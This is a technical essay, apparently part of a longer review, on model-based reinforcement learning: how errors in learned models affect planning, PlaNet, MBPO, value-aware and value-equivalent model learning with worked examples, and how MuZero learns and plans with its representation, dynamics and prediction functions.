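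This result is partly due to the design, because the planner used only the six relevant numbers, so noise on the others could not have affected it. A planner that works from images has no such filter. Most of the 55 models were artificial, and among the seven that had learned from data, neither measure predicted success.

One learned model was trained on random play, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key. When the agent reached the key in a rollout, this model predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", but the door opened only above 0.5. The planner never reached the goal, although the model's total error was similar to that of models that succeeded 97% of the time. Another model was trained only on the six relevant numbers in the state and predicted them with the smallest error of any learned model, but it succeeded in only 4% of episodes. Its rollouts drifted into states unlike its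 training data. So leaving out the irrelevant parts of the state was not enough by itself.

Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the game, a colour that had been irrelevant distinguished the safe goal from the hazardous one. The same model, with noise on that colour, fell from 97% in the first version to 82% in the second. Wang and colleagues did not test models that predict images.

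There is also an argument for accuracy as a training goal. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that, from a Bayesian point of view, learning from single steps is optimal in theory because it captures everything in the data that planning could use. This argument assumes the agent keeps track of every model consistent with its data, but a real agent has one network, or a few, of limited size.

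### Searching without drawing frames

Even a perfect frame predictor may be too slow for search. SimPLe's network took 32 milliseconds per frame, so a small search of 50 simulated steps would take 1.6 seconds per move. A standard Atari run of 200 million frames has 50 million moves, so the searches would take two and a half years. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. Schrittwieser and colleagues considered planning in pixels computationally intractable for large problems.

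One solution is to simulate only a latent state. Ha and Schmidhuber had done this in Doom, training the controller on compressed vectors without simulating frames. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, which went further by searching for actions in the latent space. Its model learns to reconstruct the camera image from the latent state and to predict the reward. During planning, PlaNet uses the reward predictions and doesn't generate images.

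Before each move, PlaNet samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions and adds up the predicted rewards for each. It keeps the best 100, samples 1,000 new sequences similar to them, and repeats this for ten rounds in total. It then takes the first action of the average plan and plans again from the next image. Each decision uses 120,000 simulated steps, which would take over an hour at SimPLe's speed. PlaNet's whole training on a task took only 10 to 20 hours on one graphics processor. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) compared PlaNet with agents that also predict images, and found those agents too slow to use with PlaNet's original planning horizon.

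Hafner and colleagues tested PlaNet on six simulated control tasks, where it received only camera images as input. They compared it with D4PG, a strong model-free agent, and with the same search run on the true simulator.

| Task | D4PG, 100,000 episodes | PlaNet, 1,000 episodes | PlaNet's search with the true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 862 | 821 | 850 |
| Reach a target | 967 | 832 | 964 |
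| Run (half-cheetah) | 524 | 662 | 656 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 985 | 700 | 825 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 980 | 930 | 993 |
| Walk | 968 | 951 | 994 |

PlaNet scored 816 on average, and the same search with the true simulator scored 880, so the learned model was nearly as good as the simulator for planning 12 steps ahead. D4PG averaged 881 but used 100 times as many episodes. On the finger task, D4PG beat even the search with the true simulator, so some of PlaNet's weakness there came from its search. PlaNet has no value function and ignores everything beyond the twelfth step.

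PlaNet's latent state has a deterministic part, which helps retain information from earlier steps, and a random part, which lets it represent several possible futures. When Hafner and colleagues removed the random part, the agent didn't learn at all. They suggest the noise may give the plans a safety margin and note that a purely deterministic model is easy for a planner to exploit.

PlaNet's search needed much less computation, but the model still learned its latent state by reconstructing images, so training gave every pixel the same weight. Schrittwieser and colleagues objected that such models use most of their capacity on detail that may be irrelevant. Hafner and colleagues, who developed PlaNet, suggested that learning without reconstruction could help in tasks with more varied images. They did not test PlaNet on Atari.

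### Keeping rollouts short

Another approach is to use a model for only a few steps at a time, on the premise that it is unreliable beyond that. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which starts each rollout from a real stored state and follows the current policy for $k$ steps. SimPLe did something similar in Atari with 50-step rollouts. MBPO uses several networks that predict the next state and reward, and picks one at random for each prediction. It then trains a policy on the simulated steps with the model-free method SAC.

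Janner and colleagues first tried to work out the best rollout length mathematically. Their bound on the gap between predicted and real returns depends on $\epsilon_\pi$, which measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$, the model's error on that data. Leaving out a constant that applies to both, adding one more step to a $k$-step rollout reduces the bound by

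$$\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

because the simulated data better reflect the current policy. The same step also increases the bound by

$$\frac{\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

because the model has one more chance to be wrong. The increase is always at least twice the reduction, so the best choice according to this bound is $k = 0$, which means not using the model.

The term $2\epsilon_\pi$ comes from assuming that the model gets much worse as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues found that the model's error actually grew more slowly, especially when the model had more training data. If the model's error under the new policy is $\epsilon_{m'}$, each extra rollout step adds only $\epsilon_{m'}/(1-\gamma)$ to the error bound. A longer rollout helps as long as $\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi$ is greater than $\epsilon_{m'}$, so a more accurate model justifies longer rollouts.

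In practice, very short rollouts worked well. On the simulated hopping robot Hopper, the best schedule increased the rollout length $k$ from 1 to 15 during training, but keeping it at 1 retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but gave worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. On the four-legged Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 environment steps as SAC did after 3 million. SAC with the same number of updates as MBPO but no model learned only slightly faster and could not match MBPO, so in this case the model provided a benefit that replaying stored data did not.

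Short rollouts also gave the policy little opportunity to exploit the model. On Hopper, the model predicted returns that closely tracked the real ones, and on the other tasks it usually underestimated them.

In theory, the value estimates can still diverge. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate this with two states and no rewards, so the correct values are 0. The agent estimates the value of state 1 as $w$ and the value of state 2 as $2w$, where $w$ is the only number it can change. Suppose the agent keeps updating state 1, and the model predicts an equal chance of moving to either state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for state 1 is 0.99 × (0.5 × $w$ + 0.5 × $2w$) = 1.485$w$. If $w$ is positive, every update increases it, which also raises the estimate for state 2 and the next target, so the values grow without limit.

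Updates to state 2 would pull $w$ back down, but the agent may rarely make them if its stored data contain few visits to that state. This failure cannot happen when the agent replays complete episodes with linear value estimates, because the stored states and transitions match. Longer rollouts can restore the match by visiting the states that the model predicts, but van Hasselt and colleagues warn that those states tend to become less and less realistic. The MBPO experiments did not show this kind of failure.

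*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) later refined the method by adapting the rollouts to the regions where the model is reliable. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that relies on its model often trains on 5 to 20 times as many simulated steps as real ones. These methods made learned models useful for control tasks whose input is a short list of numbers, but they hardly plan ahead. Their rollouts last only 1 to 15 steps, and the agent has to use a model-free value function for everything after that.

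### Would bigger video models have been enough?

These early models were small by current standards, and more capacity and data might have been enough. A perfect frame predictor would be enough for planning, since search with the Atari emulator itself beat the early learning agents on most games. A larger network can represent both the bullets and the background, and it can make fewer mistakes per step. A model that is right on 99.9% of steps completes 100 steps without an error 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a model that is right on 99% of steps. DreamerV3, a descendant of PlaNet, later showed that training by reconstruction could work well.

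However, reducing the error rate only lengthens reliable rollouts proportionally. A model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error, and games can last longer than that. At a discount factor of 0.997, even 0.1% of misplaced probability per step can shift a value by up to a quarter of its maximum. A larger network also takes longer to generate each frame, which slows search.

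Exploitation is harder to fix with scale, because a planner looks for the places where the model is too optimistic. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed recent video models for robots and other physical agents in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* and found the old problems again. They report that many models look good when they predict what follows a real recording, but get much worse when a policy acts on the model's own output. Researchers often judge these models by how realistic the video looks, and rarely measure how easily a policy can exploit them. Yu and colleagues also point out that a model can learn which futures usually follow in its training data without learning what a different action would cause.

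Their paper partly argues for better tests, and it doesn't prove that a much larger model would fail. A video model might become accurate enough for planning in a particular game, but it would have to predict the whole screen. Latent models avoid drawing the screen during search, but if they are trained to reconstruct it, their latent state still has to describe all of it.

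## What must a model get right to be value-equivalent?

In the Bellman update, the transition function appears only inside the sum $\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$, the average value of the next state. Two models that give the same average and the same expected reward therefore lead to the same update, even if one predicts the whole screen correctly and the other gets most of it wrong.

### Value-aware model learning

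Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training objective on this fact. The usual objective is maximum likelihood, which selects the model that gives the highest probability to the next states in the data. They called this "an overkill", because it ignores what the planner will do with the model. Their loss instead measures the error in the average value. For a value function $v$, the error of a learned transition function $\hat p$ in state $s$ after action $a$ is

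$$e_v(s,a) = \Big| \sum_{s'} \big[\, p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p(s' \mid s,a) \,\big]\, v(s') \Big|$$

The loss squares this error and averages it over the states and actions in the data. But the value function is unknown while the model is still learning, as *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. Farahmand and colleagues therefore specified a set $\mathcal F$ of functions that the planner might use. At each state and action, the loss uses the function in $\mathcal F$ that makes the error largest.

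Maximum likelihood also limits this error, but only loosely. Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, a paper from 2018, gives the chain of inequalities

$$\max_{v \in \mathcal F} e_v \;\le\; \lVert p - \hat p \rVert_1 \max |v| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \hat p)}\; \max |v|$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the quantity that maximum likelihood minimises. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If values reach 100 and the divergence is 0.02, the error in the average value is at most 20 and may be far less. Farahmand's extreme example is a set $\mathcal F$ that contains only constant functions. Every next state then has the same value, so the value error is zero however large the divergence is.

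At the opposite extreme, $\mathcal F$ contains every function with values between −1 and 1. The worst-case error then equals the $L_1$ distance, so the model has to match the whole distribution. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) covers a case in between, where a function may change by at most one unit per unit of distance between states. The value-aware error then equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other.

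Suppose a ball is certain to land at pixel 50. A model that predicts pixel 51 has a Wasserstein distance of 1, and one that predicts pixel 90 has a distance of 40. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite for both, because each model gives the true outcome a probability of zero. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the planner's functions form a smaller set, the Wasserstein distance is still an upper bound on the value-aware error but may overstate it.

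Finding the worst function is a hard optimisation problem unless $\mathcal F$ has a simple structure, for example if all its functions are linear. Farahmand's 2018 paper avoids this search by fitting the model only to the functions $v_0, v_1, v_2, \dots$ that value iteration produces. To compute $v_{k+1}$ from $v_k$ exactly, the model only has to give the right average of $v_k$ over next states. The agent therefore fits the model so that this average matches the values of the real next states in the data, does one round of value iteration, and then refits the model for $v_{k+1}$. A model with zero loss can replace the environment in that update, as *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) also explains.

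Farahmand proved that with unlimited data, the model's value error for a fixed function falls to that of the best model in its class. A second result bounds how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. The bound multiplies the errors made in reaching that policy by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 19,800 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so it permits very large losses, as the simulation lemma does. The 2018 paper has no experiments, and the 2017 paper compared its loss with maximum likelihood on one simple problem.

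### The definition

Grimm and colleagues studied the set of models that would be good enough, whatever loss an agent uses to find one. Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies and $\mathcal V$ a set of functions that give each state a number. A model $\tilde m = (\tilde r, \tilde p)$ is value-equivalent to the environment for $\Pi$ and $\mathcal V$ if

$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v = \mathcal T_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal V$$

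where $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ is the Bellman update computed with the model. The functions in $\mathcal V$ need not be the true values of any policy. They could be the outputs of a half-trained value network, for example, since a planner applies updates to those too. Below, "valid" means value-equivalent to the environment for the chosen sets.

### A state with irrelevant parts

In a simple example, the state has nine bits. One records whether a door is open, and the other eight represent lights that switch on or off at random at every step. The agent can push or wait, and the reward depends only on the door and the action.

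There are $2^9 = 512$ states. For each state and action, a full transition table has 512 probabilities, of which 511 are free because they add up to 1, so the table has 512 × 2 × 511 = 523,264 free numbers. But the door's next position depends only on its present position and the action, so it can be described with four probabilities. A closed door might open with probability 0.9 after a push and 0 after waiting, and an open door might stay open with probability 1 after a push and 0.7 after waiting.

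A model that has these four probabilities and the right rewards but keeps all the lights off still gives the correct Bellman update for every function that depends only on the door. If the policy ignores the lights, the updated function also depends only on the door, so the model stays correct however many times a planner repeats the update. In the grid game of Wang and colleagues, noise on the six distracting numbers did no harm for much the same reason.

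The model is not value-equivalent for policies that depend on the lights. If the agent pushes only when a certain light is on, it pushes about half the time in reality but never in the model, so the model gives this policy the wrong value. This error does not hurt the agent, because the lights affect neither the door nor the reward, and at least one optimal policy does not depend on them.

### A state that does not exist

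A model can also be valid without predicting any real next state. Suppose there are no immediate rewards and no discount. One action leads to state X, worth 10, with probability 0.4, and to states Y and Z, each worth 0, with probability 0.3 each, so its average value is 4. Another action always leads to a state worth 6.

A model that outputs only the most likely next state predicts X, so the planner values the action at 10. It then picks that action, which is actually worth 4, over one worth 6. More data would not help, because X is the most likely outcome.

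A value-equivalent model has to predict 4, which it can do by giving X a probability of 0.4 and dividing the remaining 0.6 between Y and Z in any proportion. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains more generally that two next states of equal value are interchangeable under a value-aware loss, while maximum likelihood penalises a model for predicting the wrong one.

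If the model can output only one next state, that state must have a value of 4, which none of the three real states has. A network that predicts frames has no sensible frame to output for such a state, but a latent model can output any vector to which the value function assigns 4.

The invented state is correct only for the value function the agent had at the time. Suppose the agent learns to play better from Y, and Y's value rises from 0 to 10. The true average is now 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the invented state must be worth 7. A model with all three probabilities correct gets 7 without further training.

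### More functions leave fewer valid models

The same action shows how the set of valid models shrinks. A model of this action consists of three probabilities $q_X$, $q_Y$ and $q_Z$ that add up to 1.

| Functions in $\mathcal V$ (values of X, Y, Z) | What they require | Valid models |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | any three probabilities that add up to 1 |
| (10, 0, 0) | $q_X = 0.4$ | any split of the other 0.6 between Y and Z |
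| (10, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 0) | also $q_X + q_Y = 0.7$ | only the true one, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) |

Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies to $\Pi$ or functions to $\mathcal V$ never makes an invalid model valid. The true model is valid for every choice of $\Pi$ and $\mathcal V$. When $\Pi$ contains all policies and $\mathcal V$ all functions, it is the only valid model, so none remains if the agent's network cannot represent it.

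Adding a weighted sum of functions already in $\mathcal V$ creates no new requirement, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Likewise, the update for a policy that mixes actions is a weighted average of the updates for the single actions, so one policy per action, which always takes that action, is enough to cover every possible policy.

They also worked out how quickly the set shrinks when the rewards are known. If $\Pi$ contains $m$ independent policies and $\mathcal V$ contains $k$ independent functions, the number of free dimensions left in the transition table is at most

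$$|\mathcal S|\,\big(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A| - mk\big)$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. In the example with the door and the lights, "always push" and "always wait" cover all policies, so $m = 2$. Every function that depends only on the door is a weighted sum of two functions, one equal to 1 when the door is open and the other equal to 1 when it is closed, so $k = 2$. The formula gives 512 × (1,024 − 4) = 522,240. Of the table's 523,264 free numbers, value equivalence fixes only 1,024, namely the chance that the door will be open after each state and action. Those 1,024 numbers are copies of the same four.

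### Why maximum likelihood can miss a valid model

If the agent's network can represent the true model and has enough data, maximum likelihood finds that model, which is always value-equivalent. The case for value equivalence therefore depends on networks too small to represent the true model. For these networks, Proposition 3 of the 2020 paper shows that the model with the highest likelihood may not be value-equivalent, even when the network can represent one that is.

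The paper's appendix gives an example of this. It has three states, and every step that ends in state 1 earns a reward of 1. From states 2 and 3, every action leads to state 1. From state 1, action *a* stays there with probability 0.6 and action *b* with probability 0.4, so *a* is better. The model stores only one number per action, the probability of moving to state 2, and splits the remaining probability equally between states 1 and 3.

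| | Action *a*: probability of states 1, 2, 3 | Action *b*: probability of states 1, 2, 3 | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | *a* |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | *b* |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | *a* |

Maximum likelihood sets the stored number to the true probability of state 2. For action *a*, this leaves a probability of 0.6, which the model has to split in half, so *a* appears to stay in state 1 only 30% of the time. The planner therefore picks *b* and earns 0.625 per step in the long run, 12.5% less than the 0.714 it would earn with *a*.

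States 2 and 3 lead to the same place and so always have the same value, which means that only the probability of state 1 matters when training for value equivalence. The closest the model can get to 0.6 is 0.5, and it does this by giving state 2 a probability of zero, although the agent goes there 40% of the time. This model has the worst possible likelihood, but it leads to the right action.

No model in the class is valid in this example, because none can reach 0.6, so value equivalence can help even when it holds only approximately. The case in Proposition 3 arises if *a* instead stays with probability 0.5 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.5. The model (0.5, 0, 0.5) is then fully valid, but maximum likelihood still chooses (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), under which *b* still looks better.

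Matching one function was enough here, the function that is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. Together with the constants, it generates every function that gives states 2 and 3 equal values. A Bellman update always turns one such function into another, just as updates in the door example only produced functions of the door. Proposition 4 generalises this to any set of functions that is closed under Bellman updates. If a model is valid for all policies and for functions that generate the set, then planning that starts inside the set gives the same optimal values in the model as in the environment.

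### Tests with small models

Grimm and colleagues tested whether the advantage appears in practice when the model's capacity is limited. In each test, they collected a million transitions with a random policy, then fitted one model by maximum likelihood and another by value equivalence. They planned with each model and measured how well the resulting policy did in the real environment.

The experiments used three small tasks. Four Rooms is a grid of 68 squares in which the agent moves in the intended direction 90% of the time and earns a reward for reaching one corner. In Catch, which has 250 states, the agent slides a paddle to intercept a falling ball. Cart-Pole, a balancing task, has a state of five numbers and needs a neural network instead of a table.

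The experiments on the two grid tasks limited the model's capacity by restricting the rank of its transition table. A table of rank $k$ is the product of two smaller tables, one mapping states to $k$ groups and the other mapping groups to next states. In Four Rooms, which has 68 states, a rank-10 table needs 2 × 68 × 10 = 1,360 entries per action, compared with 68 × 68 = 4,624 for the full table.

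In one set of tests, $\mathcal V$ contained the true value functions of randomly generated policies. The value-equivalent models led to better policies than the maximum-likelihood ones at every capacity, and the gap was widest for the smallest models. But those value functions were calculated exactly from the real environment, so value-equivalent training used information that maximum-likelihood training did not use and that an agent would not normally have.

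Other tests avoided this by filling $\mathcal V$ with functions that the agent's value estimator could represent. For Catch, the agent grouped similar states and gave each group a single value, so $\mathcal V$ needed only one function per group, equal to 1 inside the group and 0 outside it. For an agent that can represent only weighted sums of a few fixed functions, a model that is valid for those functions is as good as a perfect model. Value equivalence again did better in most comparisons.

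For Cart-Pole, both networks had restricted layers and predicted a single next state. The baseline minimised the squared error of that prediction. The value-equivalent version used five value networks with random weights, redrawn at every training step, and minimised the difference between their values for the predicted and the real next state. It produced better policies than the baseline, in some cases by a wide margin, even though the random networks had nothing to do with balancing a pole.

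In that test, the model only replaced the next state in stored transitions with its own prediction, and a Q-learning agent trained on the result. The agent never used the model for more than one step at a time, so the model's errors could not compound.

### Proper value equivalence

The definition above requires someone to choose $\mathcal V$, and a large enough choice forces the model to describe everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed that choice by comparing several Bellman updates in a row. A model is value-equivalent of order $k$ if

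$$\tilde{\mathcal T}^{\,k}_\pi v = \mathcal T^{\,k}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal V$$

where the superscript means $k$ updates, one after another. The 2020 definition is the case $k = 1$. As $k$ grows, the starting function matters less and less, since repeated updates converge to the policy's value function from any first guess. In the limit, the condition becomes $\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi$ for every policy in $\Pi$, where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the policy's value in the model. This is proper value equivalence, and it only requires a set of policies.

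A model can be value-equivalent and still get every transition wrong. Suppose a machine alternates between day and night and gives a reward of 1 each time day turns into night. There is only one action, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of day is 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.263, and the value of night is 0.9 times that, or 4.737. Now suppose that in the model, day and night both last forever, with a reward of 0.526 per step by day and 0.474 by night. The discounted sums of these rewards are 0.526 / 0.1 and 0.474 / 0.1, which match the true values up to rounding.

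After one update from a first guess of 0, the environment gives 1 for day and 0 for night, while the model gives 0.526 and 0.474, so the model is not value-equivalent of order 1 for all functions. After two updates both give 1 and 0.9, so it is value-equivalent of order 2, and also of orders 4, 6 and so on, but it fails again at order 3. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that if $\mathcal V$ is closed under Bellman updates, a model that is valid at order $k$ is also valid at every multiple of $k$ and in the limit. More models can qualify at higher orders, and the largest set qualifies in the limit.

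A model is properly value-equivalent for a policy exactly when one update in the model leaves the policy's true value function unchanged, so checking the limit takes only one update. For day in the example, the update gives 0.526 + 0.9 × 5.263 = 5.263. The test works with any number of updates. It helps in training because the agent does not have to recompute the model's own value function each time the model changes.

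Proper value equivalence also lets the model ignore irrelevant parts of the state even when $\mathcal V$ contains all functions. In the door example, an order-1 model that is valid for all functions has to reproduce the lights, since some functions depend on them. A properly value-equivalent model doesn't have to if $\Pi$ contains only policies whose values don't depend on the lights. For each of the 256 patterns of the eight lights, there is a valid model in which the lights always show that pattern.

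### Why deterministic policies are enough

A model is sufficient for optimal planning if it gives the correct value for every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in a given state. In a finite problem, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, both in the environment and in the model. Let $\tilde\pi$ be a deterministic policy that is optimal in the model, and $\pi^*$ one that is optimal in the environment. If $\tilde\pi$ were not optimal in the environment, $\pi^*$ would have a higher value there in at least one state. The model gives both policies their correct values, so $\pi^*$ would also have a higher value in the model, which contradicts the choice of $\tilde\pi$.

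More models can qualify as value-equivalent if they only have to match the values of deterministic policies, rather than those of all policies. Grimm and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the agent can go back and forth between two of them only if it sometimes varies its action in the same state. The model and the environment have different transition probabilities on that path, so policies that choose actions at random can have different values in the two, but every deterministic policy has the same value in both.

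The set of policies $\Pi$ cannot safely be any smaller without further knowledge of the problem, because any deterministic policy left out may be the only optimal one, and the model could then undervalue it. This makes the guarantee hard to use directly, because a grid with 104 squares and four actions has $4^{104}$, or about $4 \times 10^{62}$, deterministic policies.

### Impossible moves in Four Rooms

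Grimm and colleagues tested such models in a version of Four Rooms with 104 squares, where the agent moves in the intended direction 80% of the time. For each of several orders from 1 to 60, and for the limit as the order goes to infinity, they trained 120 models from random starting points for 500,000 steps. At higher orders, the trained models differed more from one another and more of them led to good plans, as the theory predicts.

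They then took one properly value-equivalent model and followed the environment's optimal policy in it for 5,000 simulated paths of 30 steps each. The paths included many diagonal moves, which the real grid does not allow. Such a model can still be valid because its errors cancel on average. If a real move leads to a square worth 5, a model that sends the agent diagonally to a square worth 6 half the time and to one worth 4 the other half gives the same update. The errors have to cancel for the value functions of all the policies at once, so the model's moves are not arbitrary.

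They also limited the rank of the transition table to between 20 and 104 and compared two training sets, one with only deterministic policies and one that also included policies that act at random in some states. Models trained on only deterministic policies led to better plans as the rank fell. When more models are valid, a small network is more likely to be able to represent one of them.

Each training set had 100,000 policies, a tiny fraction of all possible policies. Grimm and colleagues started with a random policy, improved it repeatedly until it was optimal, saved the versions along the way, and varied each one in 10% of the states. Most of the policies were therefore similar to those a planner would pass through, and matching those was apparently enough in this grid. As in the 2020 tests, the correct values came from exact calculations in the environment.

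### Learning without the true values

A real agent has only an estimate $v$ of its policy's value function, and the estimate may be wrong. Proposition 6 of the 2021 paper limits the damage:

$$\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal T}^{\,k}_\pi v_\pi \rVert \;\le\; (\gamma^k + \gamma^n)\,\lVert v_\pi - v \rVert + \lVert \mathcal T^{\,n}_\pi v - \tilde{\mathcal T}^{\,k}_\pi v \rVert$$

Each pair of double bars denotes the largest difference over all states. The left side measures how far the model is from proper value equivalence. The last term compares $n$ steps in the real environment with $k$ steps in the model, both followed by the estimate $v$. An agent can approximate this term from its own experience and train the model to reduce it. The remaining term depends only on the error in $v$ and goes to zero as $v$ approaches the true values.

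The discount factor reduces the effect of a wrong estimate only over long sequences. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier is 0.73 when $k$ and $n$ are both 100, but 1.90 when both are 5. With short sequences, a model can therefore match its training targets almost perfectly and still be wrong by nearly twice the error in the value estimate.

Before these papers, agents such as the Predictron, value prediction networks, TreeQN and MuZero already trained their models on rewards and values without reconstructing observations. Grimm and colleagues used a version of this bound to connect MuZero's loss to proper value equivalence for a single policy, MuZero's current one.

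## How does MuZero learn its model and plan with it?

MuZero trains its model to predict rewards, values and good moves, and uses that model to search ahead before every action. The idea of training a model only on what a planner needs was nearly four years old when MuZero appeared in late 2019. Four earlier networks had used it, but none could search far ahead in a large game.

### Earlier networks that learned to plan

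*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) built value iteration into a neural network. On a map divided into squares, one pass of value iteration is the same calculation as a convolutional layer followed by a max-pooling layer, both standard in image-recognition networks. The convolutional layer computes, for each action, the reward plus the weighted values of the neighbouring squares, and its weights act as discounted transition probabilities. The max-pooling layer then keeps the value of the best action in each square. Running the pair of layers $K$ times gives $K$ passes. Gradient descent can adjust the rewards and transitions until the resulting plan leads to good moves. After learning from examples of optimal moves on maps with random obstacles, these networks did better on new maps than networks without a planning step. But they compute a value for every state at once,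 which works only if there are few states and each move leads to a nearby one.

Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, did without the map. Their network turns its input into an abstract internal state and then applies a learned step several times. Each step outputs a new internal state, a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$, and the network combines them with a final value $v$ into one total:

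$$g^k = r^1 + \gamma^1\big(r^2 + \gamma^2(\dots + \gamma^{k-1}(r^k + \gamma^k v^k)\dots)\big)$$

Training only pushes this total towards the real return, so one internal step doesn't have to match one step of real time. It could, for instance, take the agent to the end of a corridor. The Predictron predicted events on a simulated pool table, such as a ball entering a pocket, more accurately than ordinary deep networks did. However, the Predictron's steps don't depend on actions, so it can estimate how well things will go but can't compare actions.

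*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) added actions to this kind of model. Unlike the 2015 network that predicted Atari screens, the new network predicts only rewards, discounts and values. To plan, it simulates the four most promising actions at each of the first three levels, and only the best one at deeper levels. On a grid where the agent has 20 steps to collect goals that sometimes move at random, it earned an average reward of 8.11, against 7.85 for DQN and 7.55 for a similar planner that predicted the next observation. The observation model tended to predict a blurred average of the possible next grids, whose value is not the same as the average value of those grids.

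On Atari, the value prediction network beat DQN in seven of nine games by planning three steps ahead, about half a second of play. Schrittwieser and colleagues consider it perhaps the closest precursor of MuZero. Because the network had no policy network to suggest moves, it had to run its model on every action at each point it expanded to find the four most promising ones. In Atari, this took up to 18 model steps per point.

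In *TreeQN and ATreeC*, Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) went further and placed the whole search tree inside the network. TreeQN expands every action down to a fixed depth, and they trained all its parts through the tree, so the model was trained for exactly the search that used it. TreeQN scored higher than the value prediction network in seven of the nine games. But a full tree with 18 actions has 324 branches at depth two and about 1.9 million at depth five. Farquhar and colleagues used depths of one and two on Atari, and the deeper tree was not clearly better.

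They also tried a consistency loss, which pushed each predicted latent state towards the one that the network computed from the real next frame. It gave no benefit on Seaquest, the game they used for tuning, while a loss on the predicted rewards did help. MuZero also trains with a reward loss and no consistency loss.

### The three functions

MuZero combines the abstract model from this line of work with AlphaZero's tree search. The online essay *EfficientZero*, about one of MuZero's successors, explains *Mu* as a pun on the Japanese words for "dream" and "nothing" and the Greek letter μ, a common symbol for a model.

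The program consists of three functions, all parts of one neural network:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad\quad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad\quad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations $o_1$ to $o_t$ into an initial latent state $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a policy prior $p$ (a probability for each action) and a value $v$. The superscript counts simulated steps, so $s^3$ is the latent state after three simulated actions.

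| Function | Input in Atari | Output in Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, $h$ | The last 32 colour frames, at 96 × 96 pixels, and the last 32 actions | A latent state of 6 × 6 × 256 numbers |
| Dynamics, $g$ | A latent state and one of 18 actions | A reward and the next latent state |
| Prediction, $f$ | A latent state | 18 probabilities and a value |

The 32 frames contain 884,736 numbers, and the latent state has 9,216. The input includes past actions because an Atari action doesn't always visibly change the screen. Only $h$ processes full-size images. The dynamics function works on the 6 × 6 grid, so simulating a step takes much less computation than encoding the screen, and MuZero never generates a frame.

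In board games, the latent state has the same height and width as the board. For Go and shogi, $h$ receives the last eight positions. For chess it receives the last 100, because some draws depend on earlier play, such as a long run of moves without a capture. $g$ receives a Go move as an extra grid with a 1 where the stone lands and 0 elsewhere.

The dynamics function is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always give the same result. PlaNet had failed to learn without randomness in its latent state. MuZero does not have to choose among possible futures in the same way, because its next latent state only has to lead to the right average reward and value, like the invented state worth 4 in the earlier example. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions for future work.

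### What replaced the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game for three jobs, and in MuZero the network takes over nearly all of that work.

| Job | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the position after a simulated move | An exact simulator | The dynamics function |
| Ruling out illegal moves | The simulator lists the legal moves everywhere in the tree | The environment lists them for the current position only |
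| Recognising the end of a game | The simulator stops the search there and supplies the result | The search carries on, and the network predicts the value |

MuZero can simulate illegal moves deeper in the search tree. In practice it rarely does, because the prior soon gives such moves almost no probability. The network learns the prior from real games, which never contain illegal moves.

MuZero also relies on what its network has learned when the search continues past the end of a game. During training, it treats a finished game as a state that leads only to itself, so the network should predict the same value however many more moves the search adds. Simulating moves after checkmate wastes some computation but does no harm if the network has learned this well.

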